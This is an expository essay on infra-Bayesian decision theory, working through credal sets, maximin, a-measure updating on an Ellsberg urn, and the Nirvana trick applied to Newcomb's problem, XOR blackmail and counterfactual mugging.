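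One objection to convexity is that averaging distributions under which events are independent can produce one under which they are not. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin's tosses are independent and that its probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7. The probability of two heads is then either 0.09 or 0.49. An equal mixture of the two distributions gives each toss a 0.5 probability of heads, but it gives two heads a probability of 0.29 instead of the 0.25 that independence would require. Under the mixture, a head on the first toss raises the probability of a head on the second to 0.58. A convex credal set that contains the two original distributions must also contain this mixture.

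The loss doesn't affect the choices of an agent that uses maximin, because every bet on the two tosses still has its lowest expected value at one of the two original coins. But credal sets are a poor record of opinion if they cannot distinguish an agent who is sure of independence from one who isn't. Campbell-Moore also rejects convexity, for reasons based on self-reference.

The two-toss example also shows that turning ignorance into a hypothesis takes care. The union of the two false hypotheses, 0.3 and 0.7, contains the fair coin for one toss, since 0.5 lies between them, but not for two. Every distribution in the union gives a head followed by a tail a probability of 0.21, while a fair coin gives it 0.25. The hypothesis that every toss has a probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.7, whatever came before, does contain the fair coin. An agent with this hypothesis never pays more than 30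 cents for the dollar ticket on heads that the Bayesian would sometimes buy for almost 70.

### Whether maximin is too pessimistic

Paying 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 is safe, but an agent that is always this cautious may miss out on a lot. Critics of infra-Bayesianism have made this point with more extreme possibilities, such as a meteor coming through the ceiling or the agent having a stroke in the next few seconds. Sensible people don't plan their day around either.

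Part of the complaint is mistaken, because maximin uses the distribution with the lowest expected reward, not the worst outcome. If every distribution in the set gives a stroke at most one chance in a million, the possibility of a stroke barely changes any expected reward. The complaint is more serious when the agent has no such limit on the probability and its set includes distributions under which the meteor is certain to hit.

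Appel and Kosoy reply that an infra-Bayesian agent also has a prior over hypotheses. It takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages the results by prior weight. Suppose an agent can work as usual or spend the day on precautions. Under an ordinary hypothesis, working guarantees a reward of 1 and precautions guarantee 0.6. Under a meteor hypothesis, working guarantees 0 and precautions guarantee 0.1. If the agent takes the union of the two hypotheses, working guarantees 0 and precautions guarantee 0.1, so it takes precautions. If it instead gives the meteor hypothesis a weight of 5%, working is worth 0.95 and precautions are worth 0.575, so it works. Working remains better until the meteor hypothesis has a weight of 80%.

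If precautions were useless, both choices would score 0 under the meteor hypothesis, so the hypothesis would not affect the decision, however large its weight. The same is true of a hypothesis under which everything goes wonderfully whatever the agent does.

The reply is good, but it makes the agent's behaviour depend heavily on the prior, and it isn't obvious what a prior over incomplete hypotheses means. Several incomplete hypotheses can be true at once. For example, a sequence of zeros satisfies both "every even bit repeats the one before" and "every bit is 0". The prior's weights therefore cannot be the probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses.

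Kosoy has suggested two interpretations of the weights on hypotheses. The first starts from an ideal prior over complete descriptions of the world, which no agent could use. For each description, we choose a simpler law that is true of it and give the law the description's weight. The second treats the weights as priorities. The agent wants low regret under all its hypotheses but expects complex ones to be harder to learn, so it gives less weight to its regret under those. This interpretation is enough for choosing a policy, but it makes the weights rather unlike credences.

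A prior also allows the agent to act on a hunch. Suppose it suspects that the odd bits come from someone who slightly prefers 1. The repetition hypothesis alone gives it no reason to bet on them. If the prior also contains a hypothesis that the odd bits favour 1, the agent can place occasional bets and stop if it keeps losing, so it gains something if the hunch is right and loses little if it is wrong.

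The agent still needs hypotheses that make past observations relevant to future ones. An agent predicting the tosses of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias can do well by following the observed frequency of heads. If the bias can change arbitrarily before each toss, no policy based on past tosses guarantees anything. In a dissertation, Elkin defends imprecise probability as a model of complete ignorance and of disagreement between peers, but also finds that it has shortcomings in inductive reasoning. Infra-Bayesianism has to avoid such difficulties by using narrower hypotheses, and regret bounds exist for some classes of them.

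### An urn that reverses a plan

Kovach (2021) notes that Bayes' rule has no obvious counterpart for an agent that uses maximin. The natural method, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately and keeping all the results, can make an agent abandon its best plan even when nothing surprising has happened.

An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or green in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If the ball is green, the agent receives 1 whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent is told that the ball is not green and must bet on red or blue, and it receives 1 if it is right. Ellsberg introduced an urn of this kind, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* uses one to discuss updating.

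Let x be the probability of blue, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of green is then 2/3 − x. In advance, the agent can compare two plans:

- Betting on blue wins if the ball is blue or green, with probability x + (2/3 − x), which is always 2/3.
- Betting on red wins if the ball is red or green, with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − x), or 1 − x. This is lowest when x is 2/3, where it equals 1/3.

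So planning to bet on blue guarantees 2/3 and planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3.

Now the agent hears "not green" and conditions each distribution separately. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + x), which runs from 1/3 when x is 2/3 to 1 when x is 0. The probability of blue runs from 2/3 down to 0. Betting on red now guarantees 1/3 and betting on blue guarantees nothing, so the agent switches to red.

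The agent knew from the start that it would only have to bet after hearing this announcement. If it can foresee the switch, it also knows that its policy guarantees 1/3 when another would guarantee 2/3. By the standards it held before the announcement, it should be willing to pay up to 1/3 for a device that forces it to bet on blue.

The method of updating violates dynamic consistency, which requires that if one plan is better than another in advance, and the two differ only in what the agent does after a certain observation, the better plan should still look better after that observation.

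Conditioning each distribution separately loses two pieces of information. The worst case for betting on blue is an urn with no blue balls and 60 green ones. With that urn, two-thirds of the time the agent would have received 1 without betting, which had made up for the bet's poor prospects. The announcement also had a probability of only 1/3 with that urn, while it was certain with an urn containing no green balls. After conditioning, the distributions each add up to 1 again, and neither fact can be recovered from them.

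### A-measures and the infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism keeps both pieces of information by replacing each distribution with an a-measure, which is a scaled probability distribution together with a non-negative constant. The scale shows how probable the observations so far were under that distribution. The constant is the expected reward from branches that those observations have ruled out. The value of a bet under an a-measure is its expected reward, using the scaled probabilities, plus the constant.

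To update on an observation, the agent does the following to every member of its set:

1. It deletes the outcomes that the observation rules out and does not rescale the rest.
2. It multiplies the probability of each deleted outcome by the reward the agent would have received there under its plan, and adds the results to the constant.

After "not green", an a-measure in the urn example has a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of x on blue and a constant of 2/3 − x. Three of them are:

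| Urn | Weight on red | Weight on blue | Constant | Value of betting on blue | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 blue, no green | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 30 blue, 30 green | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| No blue, 60 green | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The lowest value is 2/3 for blue and 1/3 for red, as before the announcement. The update preserves the calculation the agent made in advance, so the ranking of the plans cannot change.

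The update needs the constants as well as the scales. Suppose one distribution gives an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.01, and the agent receives a reward of 0.5 whatever happens. After the update, the scaled rewards are 0.25 and 0.005. Without the constants, the second distribution would look far worse, but only because it made the observation improbable. The constants are 0.25 and 0.495, so both totals return to 0.5.

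After updating, the agent usually normalises its set by shifting and rescaling all the values so that a constant reward of 0 across the remaining outcomes has a worst-case value of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a worst-case value of 1. The shift and scale are the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies does not change. A closed convex set of a-measures normalised in this way is an infradistribution. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every constant is 0.

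When the set has only one member, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability of the observation, e the expected reward given the observation under ordinary conditioning, and c the constant. The a-measure gives a value of pe + c. A reward of 0 everywhere in the branch would give c, and a reward of 1 would give p + c. Subtracting c and dividing by p rescales these two values to 0 and 1, and turns pe + c into e, the ordinary Bayesian value. When the set has several members, their constants differ, so subtracting a single number can't remove them all.

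The agent can also update its prior over hypotheses. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the amount the hypothesis's worst-case value would rise if the reward in the observed branch went from 0 to 1 while rewards elsewhere stayed fixed. For a precise hypothesis, that amount is the probability of the observation, as in Bayes' rule. For a credal set, it lies between the lowest and highest probabilities of the observation in the set.

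In the urn, "not green" has a probability between 1/3 and 1. Suppose the reward is 1 if the ball is green. If the reward for red and blue is 0, the worst case is an urn with no green balls, and the value is 0. If the reward for red and blue is also 1, the value is 1. The hypothesis's weight is multiplied by the difference between these values, which is 1. Suppose the agent had given equal weight to a rival hypothesis that there are exactly 30 balls of each colour. Under that hypothesis "not green" has probability 2/3, so its weight is multiplied by 2/3. After the announcement, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 2/3, or 60% and 40%.

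### Choices that depend on what did not happen

The constant makes the agent's choice depend on payoffs that it can no longer receive. Suppose that green had paid 0. Before the announcement, betting on blue would then guarantee 0 and betting on red would guarantee 1/3, so the agent would plan to bet on red and would do so after the announcement. More generally, it bets on blue if green would have paid more than 1/2 and on red if green would have paid less, even though the urn, the announcement and the two bets are the same in every case.

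The updated beliefs look even stranger than the choices. They depend on what a green ball would have paid, which should not matter if beliefs are supposed to describe the ball that was drawn. If green would have paid 1, the worst case for any bet with payoffs between 0 and 1 is the urn with no green balls, so the agent bets as if blue had a probability of 2/3. If green would have paid 0, the worst case is the urn with no blue balls, so the agent bets as if the ball were certainly red. In the comparison with the 30-30-30 urn, the incomplete hypothesis also ends up with a different weight, 60% in the first case and 1/3 in the second.

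In economics, consequentialism is the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter to a choice. The urn shows why an agent with these preferences cannot satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. To satisfy consequentialism, the agent must rank red and blue the same way whether green would have paid 1 or 0. But its plans in the two cases are opposite, so it must abandon one of them.

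Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) report in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* that theories of aversion to unknown probabilities generally have to give up one of the two principles in the title. They tested this with a variation of the three-colour urn, in which people made decisions before and after receiving a signal. Most subjects who were neutral towards unknown probabilities satisfied both principles and behaved like Bayesians, while most of those who were averse violated at least one. The result supports the claim that such aversion conflicts with holding both principles, but it cannot settle which one a designed agent should give up.

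Hanany and Klibanoff developed dynamically consistent update rules before infra-Bayesianism. The rules in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007) apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions in the set, and which ones depends partly on the agent's preferences. In the urn with green paying 1, for example, an agent could keep only the distribution with no green balls. Ordinary conditioning then gives blue 2/3 and red 1/3, which agrees with the plan. In *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2011), Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom turned this approach into algorithms, which they describe as easy to implement. They also state its drawback, which is that the update depends on which payoffs were available or on which plan was best in advance. The a-measure method has the same drawback, but it keeps every member of the set and stores the missing payoffs alongside.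 Kosoy and Appel mainly added a connection to learning, for agents that act repeatedly and need guarantees about their regret.

They defend the update on the grounds that a learning guarantee is evaluated from the prior. It covers the whole policy, including what the agent would have done after other observations, so an agent that abandons its policy whenever an observation rules out a possibility can lose the guarantee. Kosoy also notes that one can ask a Bayesian why their present credences should be tied to their past ones. Someone who wants their later choices to carry out their earlier plans has a reason to use Bayes' rule, and the same reason supports the infra-Bayesian update for sets of distributions.

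This defence is strongest when the agent chose its policy well. Sometimes an agent has good reason to trust its later reasoning more, for instance because it has since completed a long calculation. Kosoy accepts that the agent's beliefs about the outside world may then change in ways the usual rule doesn't allow, although the rule applies again if the agent treats the result of the calculation as an observation. Others have argued that an agent with limited resources, which may discover that its whole way of modelling the world was wrong, has little reason to aim for complete consistency.

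Infra-Bayesian updating is also harder in practice, because the agent has to know its reward function and its plan for the other branches before it can update, whereas a Bayesian can update its beliefs before deciding what it wants. Kosoy suspects that simpler rules, such as remembering only the current state, would perform almost as well in some environments.

### Sets of distributions and lists of guarantees

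An equivalent way to describe an infra-Bayesian belief, without using distributions, is to list the lower expectation of every possible assignment of rewards to outcomes. If the probability of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7, the list contains 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads, 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 on tails, and 1 for the two tickets together.

The list determines the set, which contains every distribution that gives each ticket an expected payoff of at least its listed value. The ticket on heads rules out probabilities of heads below 0.3, and the ticket on tails rules out those above 0.7. Mathematicians call such a list an expectation functional and its correspondence with the set a duality.

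A Bayesian's functional is linear, so two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. An infra-Bayesian functional is concave, so a combination of rewards can be worth more than the sum of its parts because the parts hedge one another. The two tickets above are worth 0.3 each but 1 together. The functional is also monotone, meaning that raising a reward never lowers the value. Under some technical conditions, every normalised functional that is concave and monotone corresponds to an infradistribution.

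With a credal set, doubling every reward also doubles the value, and adding a fixed amount to every reward adds the same amount to the value. The urn shows that updating can produce beliefs that no credal set represents. If green would have paid 1/2, the normalised value of a bet after "not green" is half its payoff on red, plus the smaller of 1/2 and its payoff on blue. A ticket that pays 1/2 on blue and nothing on red is worth 1/2, and so is a ticket that pays 1 on blue and nothing on red. No credal set could give both values, because the second ticket pays twice as much as the first and would have to be worth twice as much.

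This description makes the earlier operations simple. The agent forms a weighted mixture of hypotheses by averaging their lists entry by entry, and a union by taking the smaller entry each time. It updates by looking up the entries in which the ruled-out outcomes have the rewards they would actually have had, and then normalising. Two sets express the same belief if they produce the same list, because no choice could distinguish them.

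Economists also use concave functionals to describe risk aversion. By the duality, any such aversion can be rewritten as Knightian uncertainty with a worst case, so the resulting set might reflect the agent's tastes more than the facts. A credal set can at least be right or wrong, depending on whether it contains the true distribution. Kosoy proposes interpreting more general sets of a-measures as a property that a distribution can have to different degrees, with a guaranteed reward that depends on which distribution is true.

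## How infra-Bayesian beliefs represent a predictor: Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the simplest case involving a predictor. Unlike the contents of an urn, a predictor's behaviour depends on what the agent is going to do. Kosoy told Filan (2021) that problems with predictors are a special case of non-realizability, because an agent cannot have an exact hypothesis about something that predicts it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave the prediction unspecified, just as it can with the odd-numbered bits of a sequence.

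### Two boxes and two answers

A predictor called Omega offers the agent two boxes. Box A is transparent and always contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Omega predicted the choice before the game began, and its predictions are always right. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

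Causal decision theory rates an action by what it causes. Omega has already filled box B or left it empty, and the agent's choice can't change that. If p is the agent's credence that the box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p dollars and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000 dollars. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so the causal theorist takes both boxes.

Evidential decision theory rates an action by the expected reward conditional on taking it. Given that the agent one-boxes, box B certainly contains $1,000,000. Given that it two-boxes, box B is certainly empty and the agent gets only the $1,000 in box A. The evidential theorist therefore takes only box B. The choice only has to be evidence of what Omega did earlier, and doesn't need to affect what is in the box.

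Agents who one-box get $1,000,000, and agents who two-box get $1,000. A causal decision theorist who could bind themselves to one-boxing before Omega made its prediction would do so, because that would cause Omega to fill the box. Without a way to do this, they take both boxes. Kosoy sees this as a fault in causal decision theory, but she thinks evidential decision theory does badly against other predictors. She wanted a formal theory that does well against predictors in general.

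### Environments that respond only to actions

In reinforcement learning, an environment receives the agent's actions but never its policy. The literal version of Newcomb's problem in this form fills box B at the start with some probability p and pays the agent after it acts. Since p doesn't depend on what the agent does, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, as in the causal calculation.

Pretending that the action fills the box gives the right payoffs. An environment that pays $1,000,000 after one-boxing and $1,000 after two-boxing responds only to actions, and an agent that learns by trial and error will one-box in it. Kosoy accepts that classical reinforcement learning succeeds in the repeated version of the original problem for this reason. The pretence works because the agent sees nothing that depends on the prediction until after it has acted. If the prediction affects something the agent sees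 beforehand, as in the problems with blackmail letters and transparent boxes, the environment has to produce that observation before it has received any action.

The predictions of a hypothesis about a predictor therefore have to depend on the agent's policy. A law meets this requirement by mapping each policy to a credal set of distributions over histories. In Newcomb's problem, the agent makes one choice and sees nothing relevant first, so there are only two policies. The law maps each to a credal set containing a single distribution. For one-boxing, that distribution gives probability 1 to "take box B, receive $1,000,000", and for two-boxing, it gives probability 1 to "take both, receive $1,000".

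Writing a law out policy by policy is only practical in tiny problems. If in each of ten rounds an agent sees one of two observations and then picks one of two actions, it may have to respond to any of 2,046 observation sequences, so there are 2^2046 policies. The Nirvana trick makes it possible to build the law from parts that respond to one action at a time, as ordinary environments do, which is much easier.

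### The Nirvana trick

The trick works because maximin's worst case depends on the agent's whole policy, even if each environment in the agent's set responds only to actions. This is because different policies can have different worst environments. Appel and Kosoy use the name Murphy for maximin's imagined opponent, who picks the environment after seeing the agent's policy. The policy can therefore affect which environment the agent must plan for, even though no environment in the set receives the policy as input.

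They use this as follows:

1. For each policy, construct an environment in which Omega has predicted that policy and has filled the boxes accordingly.
2. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, send it to Nirvana, an imaginary state of infinite reward.
3. Put all these environments into one set, with no probabilities over them.

In Newcomb's problem there are two environments:

| Policy | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
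|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

For each policy, Murphy avoids the environment that leads to Nirvana and picks the one where the prediction is right. Maximin then selects one-boxing, which guarantees $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The agent can't aim for Nirvana, because it rates each policy by its worst case and every policy has an environment without Nirvana.

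The result depends on the second step, because Knightian uncertainty about the prediction is not enough by itself to make an agent one-box. Without that step, a one-boxer whom Omega had expected to two-box would find an empty box and get nothing, while a two-boxer would get at least $1,000 in either environment. Maximin would then select two-boxing.

The reward in Nirvana doesn't have to be infinite here. If it is N dollars, one-boxing guarantees the smaller of N and 1,000,000, and two-boxing guarantees the smaller of N and 1,000, so the agent one-boxes for any N above 1,000. In other problems the size matters, because a wrong prediction can greatly reduce the agent's reward while giving it only a small chance to contradict the prediction. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a wrong prediction reduces the agent's reward by 0.5, and the agent has one chance in a hundred of reaching a situation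 where it would prove Omega wrong. A Nirvana worth 1 adds at most 0.01 to the agent's expected reward, so Murphy would choose the wrong prediction. An infinite reward outweighs the loss as long as the chance is above zero. If the chance is exactly zero, the result depends on a condition called pseudocausality.

Appel and Kosoy describe both versions. Infinite reward covers more problems, but a reward of 1 in every later step is mathematically more elegant and fits learning theory better. Infinite reward also fails if policies can be random. An agent that tossed a coin to choose would contradict either definite prediction half the time, so its expected reward would be infinite in both environments, and tossing the coin would score higher than any sensible policy. This is another reason for the theory to use deterministic policies.

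### Losing probability instead of gaining reward

The later formulation removes the probability of any case in which the agent contradicts a prediction, and puts nothing in its place.

This requires weights that can add up to less than 1. A contribution gives each outcome a weight between 0 and 1, with a total of at most 1. An ordinary probability distribution is a contribution whose total is exactly 1. If the only two outcomes have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the missing 0.2 is the probability of a logical contradiction.

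A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes the zero contribution, which gives every outcome a weight of 0. It must also be downward closed, meaning that if it contains a contribution, it contains every contribution whose weights are all equal or smaller. Each member θ of the set gives a policy the sum of θ(x)L(x) over all outcomes x, where L(x) is the loss of outcome x, and the policy's expected loss is the largest of these sums. Losses are never negative, so reducing a weight can't increase the sum. Adding every contribution with equal or smaller weights than some member of a credal set therefore turns that credal set into a supracontribution without changing any expected loss.

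The sum must use losses. Missing weight adds nothing to the sum, and 0 is the best possible loss, so a contradiction counts as a perfect outcome. With rewards, a contradiction would count as the worst outcome.

If the reward is 1 minus the loss, a contribution with total weight t gives exactly the same values as an a-measure with the same weights and a constant of 1 − t. In the example above, the missing 0.2 has the same effect as a 0.2 probability of reaching a Nirvana with a reward of 1.

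The theory adapts a standard model of how a situation develops step by step, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the world is in a hidden state. This state and the agent's action determine a distribution over the next state, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. A supra-POMDP uses supracontributions instead of distributions for the initial state and for each transition.

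For a problem with a predictor, each state records a predicted policy and the observations so far. The initial supracontribution contains every distribution over predicted policies. The transition rule T then has three cases:

- If the action agrees with the predicted policy, the prediction stays the same and the next observation has the probabilities that the problem specifies for an agent with that policy.
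- If the action disagrees with the predicted policy, T returns ⊥, the set that contains only the zero contribution, so all the weight disappears.
- If the episode is over, T returns the initial supracontribution, so the prediction for the next episode is completely open again.

Write π₁ for the policy of one-boxing and π₂ for the policy of two-boxing, and a₁ and a₂ for the two actions. In Newcomb's problem, the transitions from the start are:

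- T((π₁, start), a₁) gives the state (π₁, $1,000,000) with weight 1.
- T((π₁, start), a₂) = ⊥.
- T((π₂, start), a₁) = ⊥.
- T((π₂, start), a₂) gives the state (π₂, $1,000) with weight 1.

(In the first and last lines, T also contains every smaller weight on the same state.)

Let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000. If the agent one-boxes, the sum is 1 × 0 = 0 when the prediction was π₁, and 0 when it was π₂ because no weight is left. The expected loss of one-boxing is the larger of the two sums, 0. If the agent two-boxes, the sum is 0 when the prediction was π₁ because no weight is left, and 1 × 1 = 1 when it was π₂. The expected loss of two-boxing is therefore 1, so the agent one-boxes.

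One-boxing gives a tie at 0 only because this scale makes $1,000,000 the best outcome. If the scale runs from $0 to $1,001,000, the loss is about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and 0.999 for $1,000. For both policies, the worst case is then a correct prediction, and the agent still one-boxes.

Omega doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it mispredicts every agent 1% of the time. The state then records the agent's actual policy, and the first case of the transition rule includes Omega's mistakes as ordinary chance. One-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000.

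### Whether the modeller puts the answer in

One critic of the Nirvana trick argued that the modeller builds in the result by giving infinite value to the cases where Omega is wrong, so that they are never the worst case. The modeller could just as well have excluded those cases by hand. On this view, the infra-Bayesian machinery adds nothing to the solution and only makes it look as if the theory had reached a decision. The critic would have been more impressed if the infinite reward had followed from the theory.

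The later formulation removes the infinite reward. Kosoy notes in reply that in a sufficiently general version of the theory, the transition can vanish where the description is inconsistent. This is a more natural way to treat an impossible case than rewarding the agent for reaching it. But it also partly supports the objection, because removing all the weight from a case amounts to crossing it out. The rule's advantage over crossing cases out by hand is that it also covers partial contradictions. If a policy would contradict the prediction in only 1% of cases, the model loses 0.01 of the weight and keeps 0.99, whereas someone who crossed out whole predictions would have to keep or delete all of it.

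In a later note under Appel and Kosoy's introduction, Appel said that the trick had started as a "weird hack that happens to work" but now follows from the most elegant form of the mathematics. The derivation starts with two kinds of hypothesis. A third-person hypothesis describes the whole world, including what the agent does, so it doesn't take an action as input. A first-person hypothesis takes the agent's policy as input and returns what would follow. The obvious way to turn a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one is to update it on the agent having a certain policy.

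When an infra-Bayesian agent updates on an ordinary observation, it still counts the reward it would have received in the outcomes the observation rules out. But when it considers what would follow from one policy, it has no reason to care about its rewards under other policies, so the update needs a neutral value in place of those rewards. The two simplest candidates are 0 and 1.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice depends on whether ruled-out outcomes count as 0 or 1. Let $1,000,000 be a reward of 1 and $1,000 a reward of 0.001. The third-person hypothesis allows two histories: the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, or it two-boxes and gets $1,000. Let q be the probability of the first, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If ruled-out outcomes count as 0, one-boxing is worth q and two-boxing is worth 0.001(1 − q). The lowest value of each is 0, so the agent has no basis for a choice.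 If ruled-out outcomes count as 1, one-boxing is worth q + (1 − q), which is always 1. Two-boxing is worth 0.001(1 − q) + q, which falls to 0.001 when q = 0, so the agent one-boxes.

This is because, with a value of 0, the worst case for an action is usually determined by the distribution that gave the action the lowest probability. With a value of 1, it is usually determined by the distribution that gave the action the highest probability, which is a better guide to the action's consequences. But 1 is the best possible value, so any history in which the agent acts differently from the description now counts as Nirvana.

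This derivation answers the complaint that the reward is arbitrary. Logic alone does not force the choice of 1 over 0, and part of the case for 1 is that it produces sensible behaviour, but the choice is a general rule about updating on one's own policy and does not mention predictors. The modeller still has to supply Omega's accuracy. The third-person hypothesis omits the history in which the agent takes both boxes and finds $1,001,000, because the problem states that this never happens. That information is part of the problem for every decision theory, and causal theorists still take both boxes because they compare actions while holding the contents of the box fixed. For them the omitted history is a relevant comparison, and the derivation gives them no independent reason to stop making that comparison.

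One-boxing in Newcomb's problem is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism, because evidential decision theory recommends it from the same information, and trial and error leads to it if the game repeats. Kosoy's argument for the theory is instead about learning. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how its world works, and she asks how an agent could learn this. She argues that a classical learner fails to reach the best reward in some repeated games with predictors, while an infra-Bayesian learner reaches it whenever the game satisfies pseudocausality. An agent that has the supra-POMDP for Newcomb's problem among its hypotheses must learn to one-box to achieve low regret on that hypothesis.

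### No credence about the agent's own choice

An evidential theorist has to condition on each available action, which is defined only if the action has a probability above zero. An agent certain that it would two-box could not calculate the value of one-boxing. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this problem because the policy is an input to the law. Its beliefs cover Omega's prediction, but they form a set that contains every distribution over the possible predictions, so no probability in the set represents how likely the agent is to one-box or two-box.

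If the agent had a precise credence q that it will one-box, that credence would fit its actual choice only at the point of exact indifference. Suppose the third-person hypothesis uses a single number for q instead of a range, on a scale where $1,001,000 is 1. One-boxing is then worth about 0.999q + (1 − q), and two-boxing is worth about q + 0.001(1 − q). If q is 0.9, these come to 0.999 and 0.900, so the agent one-boxes. If q is 0.9999, they come to 0.9990 and 0.9999, so the agent two-boxes. It is almost sure it will one-box, so it expects that two-boxing would almost certainly contradict the hypothesis and earn the reward for doing so. The switch happens at a credence of about 99.9%. Below that the agent one-boxes, so its credence should be 1, and above it the agent two-boxes, so its credence should be 0. Alice, who will be promoted only if she doubts it, has the same problem with a threshold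 of 50%.

Evidential decision theory has the opposite weakness, as a problem about cosmic rays shows. An agent can go left for a reward of 0.4 or right for 0.5. Cosmic rays have a small chance of flipping its decision and damaging its later reasoning, which gives a reward of 0. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will go left, and thinks that if it goes right, cosmic rays will almost certainly be the cause. It therefore expects a reward close to 0 if it goes right, so it goes left, which confirms its belief that it would.

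If an infra-Bayesian agent uses that single distribution, with probability 0.999 of going left normally and 0.001 of going right because of cosmic rays, it makes a different mistake. Going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001, or 0.4006. Going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999, or 0.999, all of which comes from contradicting the hypothesis. The agent goes right, which is correct here, but it would have gone right even if the reward there had been 0.

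The remedy is to add a second distribution, in which the agent intends to go right and cosmic rays send it left with probability 0.001. The worst case for going left is still 0.4006. The worst case for going right now comes from the new distribution and is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001, or 0.5005. The agent goes right for the proper reason, which is that the reward there is higher. If going right really did cause the cosmic rays, the set would instead contain one distribution in which the agent is certain to go left safely and another in which it is certain to go right and be hit. The worst cases would be 0.4 for left and 0 for right, and the agent would go left. In both sets, each action is likely under at least one distribution, so the agent gets a realistic estimate of what each would lead to.

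Appel explains why an agent should be this uncertain about itself even though it makes the choice. The agent can look up what its beliefs predict it will do, reason further, and then act against the prediction. Relative to its own beliefs, the agent is like an opponent with more computing power, and Knightian uncertainty suits such opponents.

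## Blackmail, counterfactual mugging and transparent boxes

Evidential decision theory and infra-Bayesianism both one-box in Newcomb's problem. They are easier to tell apart in problems where the agent sees something before it acts, such as a letter, a coin flip or the contents of a box. Causal and evidential decision theorists update on what they have seen and then compare actions. An infra-Bayesian agent compares whole policies, including what each would do after observations that may never come. This leads it to the best policy in most of the problems below, but it can miss the best policy when it has no way to show that a prediction was wrong.

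The calculations use Gelb's model from Newcomb's problem. Murphy, the imagined opponent, chooses which policy the predictor expected. Any case in which the agent acts against that prediction gets zero weight, so it adds nothing to the expected loss.

### XOR blackmail

An agent's house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent perfectly. He has a letter that asks for $1,000 and states that exactly one of the following is true:

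- There are no termites, and you will pay.
- There are termites, and you will not pay.

He sends the letter if and only if this statement is true. ("XOR" is the logical term for "one or the other but not both".)

An agent that would pay therefore gets the letter only when it has no termites (99% of the time), while an agent that would refuse gets it only when it has termites (1% of the time). The policy affects when the letter comes but not whether the agent has termites.

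Evidential decision theory recommends paying. Given that the agent has the letter and pays, there are no termites and it loses $1,000. Given that it has the letter and refuses, there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because the termites are either already there or not, and paying only adds $1,000 to the loss. The causal theorist does better here, since agents who refuse lose $10,000 on average and agents who pay lose $10,990.

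For the infra-Bayesian calculation, let the loss be 0 for losing nothing, 0.001 for losing $1,000 and 1 for losing $1,000,000.

| Agent's policy | Blackmailer expected it to pay | Blackmailer expected it to refuse | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0 | 0.01099 |
| Refuse | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the agent pays but the blackmailer expected it to refuse. With no termites, no letter comes and the loss is 0. With termites, the letter comes, the agent pays, and that case's weight of 0.01 disappears. Now suppose the agent refuses but the blackmailer expected it to pay. The letter comes whenever there are no termites, and the agent's refusal removes that case's weight of 0.99. The remaining weight of 0.01 is on the case with termites and no letter, where the loss is 1. Refusing has the lower worst-case loss, so the agent refuses.

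The letter's arrival does not change this. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the expected loss from the branches it has ruled out, so its totals after opening the letter are still 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. The evidential theorist drops those branches and compares a loss of 0.001 for paying with a loss of 1 for refusing.

### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, both older theories do badly. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all this and sees the coin land heads.

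Causal decision theory recommends refusing, because paying costs $100 and brings nothing in return. Evidential decision theory also recommends refusing. The agent already knows that the coin landed heads, so paying is not evidence that it will receive anything. But an agent that pays gains an average of $4,950 a game, while an agent that refuses gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

Let the loss be 0 for gaining $10,000 and 1 for losing $100. Ending with nothing then has a loss of 10,000/10,100, or about 0.990.

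| Agent's policy | Predictor expected it to pay | Predictor expected it to refuse | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

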